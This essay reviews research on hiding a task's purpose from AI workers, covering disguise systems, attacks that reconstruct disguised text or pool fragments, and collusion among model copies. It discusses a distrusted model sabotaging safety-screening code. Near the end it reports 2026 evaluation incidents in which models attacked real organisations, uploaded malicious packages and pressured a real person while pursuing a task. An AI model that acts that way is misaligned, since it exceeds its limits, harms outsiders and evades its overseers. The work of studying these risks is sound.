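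In the main experiments, accuracy on four sets of questions was only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower than with the original text. On average, the altered texts kept 3.1% of the sensitive words and phrases, compared with 63.1% for HaS. The local model had 14 billion parameters and the model answering the questions had only eight billion, so a real client would have had little reason to consult the smaller model. A further test with GPT-5 is more realistic. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

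| Questions | Local model alone | GPT-5, original text | GPT-5 through CROSS-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 23.4 | 46.4 | 44.6 |
| Finance | 61.0 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
| Stories | 39.9 | 72.9 | 71.3 |

CROSS-MAP kept more than 90% of the gain from using GPT-5. This is better evidence of usefulness than PriCon's perfect scores, because there was room to do worse. But the questions come with a text to consult, so the model can often answer by following who did what, without knowing much about the subject.

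Altering requests worked less well for open-ended writing. In a test that required sentences containing given concepts, the share of concepts included fell from 93.2% to 89.1%, and similarity to reference texts (ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.587 to 0.414. The altered requests also kept 18.9% of their sensitive words and phrases, six times as many as in the question-answering tests.

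### Attacks on the codebook

Mao and Zhao tested attackers who knew more than PriCon's guesser apparently did. One had access to the model that alters the texts and to part of the codebook. It proposed possible originals, ran them through that model and learned to prefer those whose altered versions resembled the text it had seen. The table shows the average similarity between its reconstructions and the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

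| Share of the codebook known | Encyclopaedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.78 |

An attacker that knew little of the codebook recovered little of the text. But this attacker was a model with three billion parameters, and a provider could use a much more capable one.

Another attacker, with no inside knowledge, made up to 50 guesses at each sensitive word or phrase. It restored 1.1–1.5% of these words and phrases exactly in texts protected by CROSS-MAP. The same attack restored only 16–41% in unprotected texts, where the words were in plain view, so the low rates for CROSS-MAP are partly due to a weak attack.

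A capable reader may also recognise a text from its structure. In one example, CROSS-MAP turns a passage about adolescents into one about industrial equipment. The original explains that IQ scores stay stable because the tests compare people with others of the same age. In the new version, machines do not improve on bench tests because they are scored relative to similar models from the same batch. A psychologist who suspected a disguise might well think of IQ. A more distant subject hides the wording better, but in another test it reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 86.9%.

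Similar claims for an earlier system, *Semantic Encryption* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), are weaker than its name suggests. The system retells a patient's blood-sugar readings as measurements of air pollution and leaves the numbers unchanged. The cloud model solved 83–84% of disguised mathematics problems, far more than with methods that replace words at random. The proof of perfect secrecy assumes that a random key selects the new version, making it independent of the original. But the system uses a trained model to choose a suitable new version, and Chen and colleagues do not show that those choices are random.

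The unchanged numbers may also reveal the topic, since blood-sugar readings fall within a typical range. Unlike a ciphertext, the disguised problems in the mathematics tests still resembled the originals. They scored about 0.8 for word overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

### Tasks that depend on the real subject

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PriCon is poorly suited to questions whose answers depend on their context, such as what a particular medicine does. If the local model retold such a question as one about fertiliser, the cloud model would answer with facts about fertiliser. A codebook could replace the names in that answer but could not turn it into medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest looking up the facts for such questions in a local database instead.

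Mao and Zhao likewise concede that their method struggles more with tasks that depend heavily on meaning, and they leave contract review and sensitive emails for future work. They add that an altered text may contradict known facts, which can reveal that it was altered and help an attacker narrow down the original.

The takeover firm would run into this problem with its pension note. A shortfall can look smaller than it is if the company assumes its pensioners will die earlier than they probably will. A worker that knows about pensions would look for this assumption. If the note came disguised as a report on the service life of machines, the worker might copy the assumption into its summary without realising it was important.

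The firm could keep the subject but disguise the company by changing the names and scaling all the amounts by the same factor. The worker could then apply its knowledge of pensions, and the firm could reverse the changes in the summary. But the original note is public, so a provider that suspected a disguise could search published accounts for a note with the same wording and proportions.

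## Does splitting a task keep each worker from seeing its purpose?

When a task depends on its real subject, a client can leave the text undisguised and give each worker only a piece of it. This can hide the task's purpose from a worker if its piece reveals little about the whole and nobody collects the pieces. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI workers, and the second is especially hard when one provider runs them all.

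### Fragments and shares

Splitting a task hides less than secret sharing does, because a fragment of a text is not random the way a share is. A worker who reads "the trustees and the company have agreed to" can guess that a pension fund needs more money. On a medical form, the name of a diabetes drug reveals the illness, even if the patient's name goes to another worker.

In *CrowdMask* (2017), Kaur, Gordon and colleagues measured how much people can infer from fragments of pictures. They wanted crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, to black out private details in photographs without seeing the whole picture. In one test, workers saw all or part of a face and then tried to pick the same person from six photographs. They succeeded about 60% of the time after seeing the whole face, 13% after seeing one of three segments and 7.9% after one of sixteen. Random guessing would succeed 16.7%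 of the time, so even cutting the face into three seems to have hidden the person's identity, although only 15 people took that part of the test.

The type of object was much harder to hide. Every worker who saw a fifth of a face recognised it as a face, and 70% of those who saw a tenth of a credit card picked "credit card" from five options. Workers could also predict what was in parts of the picture they had not seen, which nobody could do with secret shares. A torso, for example, shows where the face must be. In a test with ten images, about 95% of the neighbouring segments that workers jointly marked as private were private, and they found about 92% of all the private ones.

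Splitting a task can hide whom it concerns without hiding its purpose. For example, a worker who cannot tell which company a fragment concerns may still see that somebody is examining a company before buying it.

Task fragments also reveal their purpose gradually, whereas two of three secret shares reveal nothing and adding the third reveals the whole secret. Suppose one client in 1,000 is planning a takeover, and each of the firm's three requests, about pensions, loans and merger control, is five times as likely to come from such a client as from any other. A worker that sees one request should put the probability of a takeover at about 0.5%. An observer who sees all three should put it at about 11%, if the requests are independent given the client's purpose.

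### Local tasks and global secrets

According to *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing* (Kajino, Baba and Kashima, 2014), cutting up the material works best when a worker can do the task from a small part of it (a local task) but would need a large part to infer the secret (a global secret).

They tested this with 500 photographs of people engaged in one of ten activities, such as fishing, cooking or playing the guitar. Workers had to mark the heads without learning the activity. Each photograph was 500 by 500 pixels, and workers saw square cut-outs 50 to 300 pixels wide. In a separate test, workers looked at cut-outs containing heads and chose the activity from a list. The researchers measured leakage as the mutual information between the picture and the workers' guesses. This measure also counts consistent wrong guesses, because a false belief about somebody can do harm too.

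Workers marked heads about equally well with all cut-outs wider than 100 pixels, and a 100-pixel cut-out covers only 4% of the picture's area. But leakage kept rising as the cut-outs grew. A client can therefore find a size just large enough for the task and avoid most of the leakage from larger pieces.

Transcribing forms is another local task, since a worker can copy a date of birth without knowing the patient's diagnosis. Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier system in which workers marked the fields on a blank medical form. Software could then cut completed forms into single fields for other workers to type out.

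Summarising a pension note is not local in this sense, because the shortfall on one page may depend on a life expectancy assumption stated ten pages later. By contrast, the firm's merger control question, whether competition authorities would let it buy the target, reveals the takeover by itself, however carefully the firm distributes its other questions.

A laboratory that wants help with its screening program can request a local task, such as a function that splits text into sentences, without hinting at the program's purpose. But requesting a function that scores text for attempts to manipulate the reader would almost inevitably reveal that purpose.

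Workers may also need to know the purpose to do their piece well. Kaur and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for blacking out private details in pictures. The set that told workers what the client wanted to learn from the picture worked best, because they could then leave the relevant parts visible.

### Replacing one question with nine

The firm could ask only general questions, such as which mergers need approval and how authorities define a market, then apply the answers to its own deal itself. *Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes GTKA, a system that trains a small local model to write such questions. The local model turns a sensitive question into nine general ones, sends them to a cloud model and combines the replies into an answer to the original.

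The training pits this model, the generator, against an attacker:

1. The generator writes four different sets of nine questions for each sensitive question.
2. The attacker, another language model, trains on these sets and the original questions to become better at reconstructing the originals.
3. Each set gets a score, which rises with the similarity between the final answer and a reference answer and falls with the similarity between the attacker's reconstruction and the original question. Quality has twice the weight of secrecy.
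4. The generator trains to prefer the best of the four sets to the worst.

After five rounds, Yao and colleagues tested the system on 2,575 biomedical questions that GPT-5 had written from research articles. An attacker read what the client had sent and ranked passages by how likely each was to be the source of the original question. The table gives answer quality as a ROUGE-L score from 0 to 100.

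| Method | Answer quality | Attacker's first guess is right | Right passage in attacker's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 12.61 | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |
| Sensitive details filtered out | 12.78 | 21.48% | 39.65% |
| Words replaced | 13.72 | 19.33% | 37.02% |
| Dummy text added | 14.36 | 19.89% | 37.99% |
| Words' numerical representations altered | 14.85 | 20.56% | 38.72% |
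| GTKA | 16.42 | 18.41% | 36.14% |
| Question sent openly | 19.17 | Not reported | Not reported |

GTKA closed 58% of the quality gap between the local and cloud models, compared with 34% for the next best method. The gain in secrecy was much smaller. The attacker's first guess was right only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points less often than with the other methods. With 2,575 questions, each of these rates has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over word replacement could be due to chance. GTKA also came first in three other tests, two of them on legal questions, so it probably has a small advantage.

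Such a small advantage suggests that an attacker recognises a question mainly by its subject matter, which every useful request has to keep. Yao and colleagues also trained a version for secrecy, with no reward for good answers. The attacker still ranked the right passage in its top three 33.2% of the time, only seven points below the 40.3% for a version trained solely for quality. Even the lower rate is far above chance, since the ranking scores imply that the attacker chose from at least 16 passages, and three random picks would then include the right one at most 19% of the time.

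A real provider could probably do better than this attacker, a model with three billion parameters. Three human experts who tried the same kind of attack got 21.67% right on their first guess. The paper reports no attack results for questions sent openly, so it is unclear how much protection GTKA gives overall.

The paper's example shows how general questions can still reveal their subject. The original question is about how the Wnt signalling pathway works in cartilage cells. The general questions avoid naming the pathway, its main protein or the type of cell. One of them asks how a molecule that binds to a receptor can keep proteins from being broken down. The cloud model's reply gave Wnt as an example and named the protein, both of which the client was trying to hide. This doesn't show that the model had identified the client's topic, but a suspicious provider could check which topics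 would explain all nine questions.

GTKA makes this check easy because it sends all nine questions to the same provider. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that using several providers could offer more privacy and leave this for future work.

### Doing the revealing parts at home

A client can also keep some pieces away from outside workers. In *P2Skill*, a system by Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), a small local model splits a request into subtasks and marks those that contain personal details. It sends unmarked subtasks to the cloud unchanged. It answers some marked subtasks itself and rewrites the others before sending them, and a pattern checker holds back any rewrite that still contains something like a phone number or an email address. The local model then combines the answers.

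With the best of three local models, P2Skill still let 15.6% of the identifying details in 600 real user requests reach the cloud. Presidio let through 46.4% of the same details, and PAPILLON let through 26% to 79%, depending on the local model. Most of the details that P2Skill's best local model missed were in subtasks it had wrongly marked as containing none.

Splitting seems to have contributed little to this result. The system produced only 621 subtasks from the 600 requests, because it doesn't split a single request and most were evidently single requests. Ryu and colleagues also tried a version without splitting. If any part of a request was private, the local model answered all of it, and otherwise the whole request went to the cloud. This version had a better combined score for privacy and quality with both local models they tested it with.

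For many of these requests, the client did not need the cloud. The best local model's own answer was at least as good as the cloud model's for 87.7% of requests, compared with 69.0% for P2Skill's answers.

P2Skill's rewrites are meant to preserve the user's intent, and it is not designed to hide a request's purpose. But the takeover firm could use the same kind of routing to hide its own. If it sent out only the pension note and handled the loan agreements and merger rules on its own computers, an observer would see one request instead of three. In the earlier example, that would keep the estimated probability of a takeover at 0.5% instead of 11%. The firm would then need people or a local model good enough to handle the parts it kept, which may well be the hardest ones.

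### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests how well a model can put such pieces together when several agents each hold one table of data. For example, one agent has the name that belongs to each customer number, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has the insurance claims. Each table reveals little on its own, but together they show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

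The researchers wrote 119 scenarios, with both harmful and harmless conclusions that an attacker could reach only by questioning several agents. The attacker was a 32-billion-parameter model with a correct plan of what to ask. A similar attacker without the plan would probably succeed less often.

The agents used one of several defences. In the weakest, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data before answering. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent also knew which combinations of facts were sensitive, kept a record of earlier questions and estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. In the consensus defence, the agents pooled their records and voted, and they refused to answer if any agent voted against it.

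| Model running the agents | Outcome | Step-by-step reasoning | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Attacks that succeeded | 68.9% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmless tasks completed | 68.9% | 57.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded | 65.9% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmless tasks completed | 65.9% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Attacks that succeeded | 29.5% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
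| GPT-5 | Harmless tasks completed | 63.6% | 61.6% | 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, the agents running on Qwen and Gemini blocked harmful combinations no more often than harmless ones. This is unsurprising, because no single answer gave them a reason to refuse. The theory-of-mind defence stopped most attacks but also made the agents refuse more legitimate questions. The consensus defence let through somewhat more attacks but preserved more of the useful work.

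Both defences rely on working out what the questioner wants, which the takeover firm hopes its workers cannot do. More capable models may be better at this. When agents that knew the sensitive combinations also had a record of earlier questions, the share of attacks GPT-5 stopped rose from 75.9% to 92.1%. The same record helped Gemini only slightly and made Qwen a little worse. All three models date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

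The agents in this experiment were guarding data, whereas the firm's workers would receive it. But anyone who collects the firm's requests can combine them as the attacker did. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes such an attack, SNOOP, on AI agents that browse the web. A model infers the intent behind each part of the agent's browsing, merges these intents into one main intent and writes the question the user probably asked. Over several rounds, it also builds a profile of the user.

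A client can train an agent to leave fewer clues. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. During training, an adversary model receives only the searches and tries to infer private information from all of them together. The agent is penalized for each search that helps the adversary, even if that search would be harmless on its own. This method rightly targets what the searches reveal together, but the agent learns to hide only what that adversary can infer.

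### Who might pool the pieces?

Studies of crowd workers usually assume that most workers do not collude, and with people this is often reasonable. Suppose a client cuts a document into n pieces and gives them to n workers picked at random from N, of whom J are colluding. Kajino and colleagues calculate the probability that the colluders get at least two pieces as

1 − C(N − J, n) / C(N, n) − J × C(N − J, n − 1) / C(N, n)

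where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four pieces and 1,000 workers, it gives these results:

| Colluding workers | Probability that they get at least two pieces |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 500 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

If all the workers run at one provider that keeps the requests, the last row of the table applies. Using several providers helps, but there are not many to choose from. Suppose two of five providers share data. If three pieces each go to a different provider chosen at random, those two would get two of the pieces between them 30% of the time.

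The formula also assumes that the client decides who gets which piece. On many crowd-work platforms, workers choose their own jobs, so a group can look for pieces of the same document. A client that assigns the work itself can make sure no worker gets two related pieces.

An outsider can also recruit workers to collude. In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested this by posting a five-cent job that sent workers to a second job, where they had to copy text from an image. When the image showed a realistic credit card, 32.8% of workers passed the card's details back to the first employer, compared with 62.1% when the card was obviously fake. In a version that did not ask workers to pass on anything, 73.8% finished the job, so many workers seem to have refused because the request looked harmful.

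Lasecki and colleagues point out that the harm from collecting pieces of information can grow faster than the number of pieces. A postcode, gender or date of birth alone reveals little about someone, but the three together identify 87% of people in the United States. They conclude that dividing the work protects against individuals but not organised groups, and that it can spoil tasks that need context.

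A further difficulty is that workers that are copies of one model do not decide independently. Suppose four people each hold a quarter of a card number, and each has a 32.8% chance of selling their quarter. If they decide independently, a buyer gets all four quarters only 1.2% of the time. Four copies of one model that receive the same offer will tend to make the same choice, so the buyer's chance of getting all four could be close to 32.8%.

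Collusion among copies of a model is also harder to detect. *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes using workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to be colluding, and choosing workers accordingly. But two copies of a model often give the same answers, including the same mistakes, without any contact, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are pooling information.

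Even so, copies of a model do not know what the others have seen unless something connects them, such as shared memory or shared files. Without such a connection, a copy that receives the pension note learns nothing about the loan request. A laboratory that runs its own model can remove these connections and start each copy fresh. This puts it in a better position than the takeover firm, which has to trust its provider not to combine the requests.

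The laboratory still has to pass results from one subtask to the next. A copy that writes part of a program might, intentionally or not, leave a comment that helps a later copy recognise the project. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites research in which leakage rose with collusion and with the depth of the network connecting the agents. If the laboratory later trains a model on its records, the new model may learn from all the pieces at once.

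Copies may be able to act together without exchanging information. If one copy weakens every function that looks like part of a safety system, others with the same disposition may do the same, even though each sees only its own piece. Dividing the work among different models makes this less likely, although models trained on similar data may still share some dispositions.

Someone also has to split the task and combine the results, and whoever does this knows the purpose. GTKA gives both jobs to a small model on the client's own computer. The laboratory could use its staff or an older model it trusts for them, but not the model it suspects.

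The takeover firm has less control over who sees its requests together. Opening separate accounts with one provider would not help much if every request names the same target. Sending the requests to different providers also fails if the firm uses a forwarding service that sees them all. The firm would do better to choose providers that have no access to each other's records, send each one a request that many other clients might send, and answer the merger question itself.

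## What does it cost to keep a worker ignorant?

A worker that does not know what its work is for may do it worse and may miss dangers that an informed worker would notice. Suppose the pension note mentions in passing that the trustees can demand immediate payment of the whole shortfall if the company changes hands. A student's summary can leave this out, but it may be the most important sentence in the note for the takeover firm. The worker will probably omit it because the firm has hidden the main reason to include it.

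Researchers have measured the drawbacks of some disguises. PriCon used roughly four to five times as many tokens as an undisguised request, and GTKA lost about two fifths of the improvement the cloud model could have provided. Most of the evidence on how ignorance itself affects people's work is older and less clear-cut.

### Faster calculations at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the explosion of an atomic bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army chose clever young men to run the machines but did not tell them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for him to explain the work to them. The men then improved the procedure, worked at night without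 supervision and invented several of the programs. They finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

They also found a quicker way to correct mistakes. An error on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, so they reran about ten cards around it instead of all fifty. Someone who knew nothing about the bomb could have noticed this too, but would have had less reason to look for it.

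This is one participant's recollection, and no control group stayed uninformed. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives similar figures. Before the lecture, which was probably in April 1945, the group completed less than one simulation a month, and from April to July it completed twelve. But Archer attributes a major part of the gain to running up to three problems at once on otherwise idle machines. The group also had new multiplying machines, and Feynman had replaced a manager who, by Feynman's account, neglected the work to play with the equipment.

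These changes do not fully explain the improvement. The new multipliers had been in use since November 1944, yet the group completed nothing in March. Running three problems at once could at most triple the output, and the operators may have worked harder at running them together because they now cared about the results. Knowing the purpose probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

### Ten minutes each

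In autumn 2018, Ought tested how well people could solve a problem if each worked on it only briefly. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers for problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes on a problem to make notes and write code, then handed both to someone who had not seen any of the work.

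The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem started, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is rough because the work was spread unevenly and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. The players also had little practice working this way, and Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

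The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending entire turns reading what others had tried. They made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

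All the players could read the original puzzle, so the experiment tested the effects of limited time and context, not of a hidden purpose. Players who did not know the puzzle could still have written the test for prime numbers, but they could not have worked out that it was needed. Some of the overhead would be smaller for AI workers, since a current model can read ten pages of notes in seconds.

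### Can every large problem be divided?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that dividing work in this way can solve problems in general. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But he argues that a plan that depends on division has to keep dividing every part of the problem, and that it fails if one piece remains too large for a worker with a narrow view. He adds that the start-ups he worked at had plenty of trouble coordinating, though they had only about 20 people, who mostly shared the same aims.

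Some readers replied that human organisations are a poor guide, because many of their problems come from members who want different things. Copies of one model might not have this problem, and they could be cheap enough to run that most of them could do nothing but coordinate the rest. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still need to find out what others must give up because of their choices. He also thought designing good coordination might be as hard as the problem it was meant to solve.

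Another reader supported his point about information with an example from the early pandemic. The members of a shared house trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They no longer had to once they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each unit of risk they took.

Wentworth is more optimistic about dividing up mathematics than any work that involves the real world. This seems right, since a mathematician can check the proof of a small result without knowing which larger theorem depends on it.

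The dispute is about workers who may know the overall goal. Hiding the goal makes coordination harder. A client could tell each worker how much an error would matter without explaining why, much like the housemates' price. This might suit the takeover firm, but it would be risky for a laboratory that distrusts its own model. If the laboratory asked for unusual care with one function in its screening program, the model would learn which function was worth sabotaging.

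### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Feynman also describes how secrecy put lives at risk at Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that separated the explosive form of uranium from the rest. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know even that. The Army wanted to keep it that way.

The danger came to light because Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when it measured how much of the explosive uranium its samples contained, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

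The Army had considered this risk. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and slow neutrons are much more effective at sustaining it. Feynman estimated that in water, a hundredth of the amount could start a reaction that released deadly radiation.

When Feynman toured the plant, he found the danger was even greater than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but missed the boxes on the other side of the same wall. A stack's safety depended partly on what was next door, so someone who knew only one room could not have judged it, even with the right formula.

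The remedies were simple. The staff needed to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keep the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give them these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained to the staff. The colonel agreed, and the staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

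The National Park Service confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety, but the details come from his own account, told decades later. He may have been too pessimistic about rules, since people follow many safety rules without knowing the reasons for them. Rules work less well in situations their author did not foresee, such as a second stack behind a wall. At Oak Ridge, the client also could not explain the danger without giving away much of the secret, because the uranium was dangerous for the same reason it was useful in a bomb.

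### Models with a false account of their surroundings

The Oak Ridge workers lacked information, whereas AI models in several 2026 incidents had false information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Anthropic did not intend to mislead the models, but their instructions described a simulation with no internet access when a misconfiguration had left access open.

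One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' false belief about where they were. It also thought the incidents would probably not have happened if the instructions had stated which systems were part of the exercise. In September, it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and blamed the models more. It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

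In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of evidence from its run separately. They judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered information. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model at least considered this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to continue with the upload. It abandoned its original upload method only when a message explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

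A true account does not always prevent harm either. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, ran a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic later replayed this run, adding a warning before the attack that real people could be harmed. The warning reduced the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real had little effect, and the share of replays in which the model stopped rose from 2% to 5%.

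These incidents show that a false account of the context can itself cause harm, because a worker may use it to explain away signs that something is wrong. They do not show that hiding a purpose is dangerous in general, since the models knew what they had been asked to do but were wrong about where they were doing it.

This matters more for cover stories than for omissions. A firm that leaves out its takeover plan has told the worker nothing false. But a worker that is dividing medical supplies and believes PriCon's data-centre story has no reason to warn that patients may die if a hospital has to wait.

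Letting the worker stop may reduce the danger. Another of Anthropic's models had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. In replays, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it ended the task every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. A client that keeps its worker ignorant could likewise invite it to stop and report anything that doesn't fit.

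Concealment can also keep a worker from recognising harmful work and refusing to do it.

### Which subtasks suffer least

Los Alamos also had work that people could do well without knowing its purpose. Before the IBM machines arrived, the laboratory tested their program with women at desk calculators. Each woman performed one operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the result on. Feynman recalls that this was much faster than having each person do every step. In a later race, Archer writes, the human calculators kept up with the machines for a couple of days before tiring. One wartime calculator, whose recollections the Atomic Heritage Foundation has published, knew only that the work was connected with the war and might help end it quickly. Knowing more was unnecessary because the arithmetic didn't depend on what the numbers were for.

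| Subtask | Likely loss from not knowing the purpose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cubing a number | Almost none | The right answer never depends on the purpose |
| Writing a test for prime numbers | Small | The client can try it on numbers whose answers it knows |
| Summarising a pension note | Moderate | What belongs in the summary depends on the reader |
| Deciding how strict a screening program should be | Large | The worker has to weigh missed manipulation against false alarms |
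| Storing purified uranium | Potentially fatal | Safety depends on what the material is and what is nearby |

Keeping the worker ignorant does the least harm on narrow tasks, because they leave the worker little to decide. Tasks that serve many purposes also tend to have established standards, so the worker does not have to ask what the particular client wants. Mao and Zhao note that systems which protect text by adding random noise often focus on tasks where fine detail matters little, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

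A client that can check the answers can make up for some of the lost quality by taking more time. Suppose an informed worker is right 90% of the time and an uninformed one 70% of the time. If the client can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, it needs an average of 1.11 attempts with the informed worker and 1.43 with the uninformed one, or about 29% more. If it cannot check, it has to accept three times as many wrong answers with the uninformed worker.

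This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A worker that leaves out the trustees' right to immediate payment because it was not told about the takeover will probably leave it out on every attempt. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model would not help, since they all lack the same information.

The tasks least affected by a worker's ignorance are often also the ones whose purpose is easiest to hide. Asking for a test for prime numbers reveals little, since many clients with different aims need one. But a request to decide how strictly a program should screen for manipulation reveals what the program is for, and the worker needs to know much more about the project to answer it well. A laboratory that distrusts its model therefore has two reasons to leave that decision to its own staff.

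The pension note is a harder case. The firm can easily disguise the request, but the summary may then omit what the buyer needs. The firm could instead ask for a list of every circumstance in which the trustees can demand money. The list would include a change of ownership without singling it out, but the firm would have to think of that question itself and read a longer answer.
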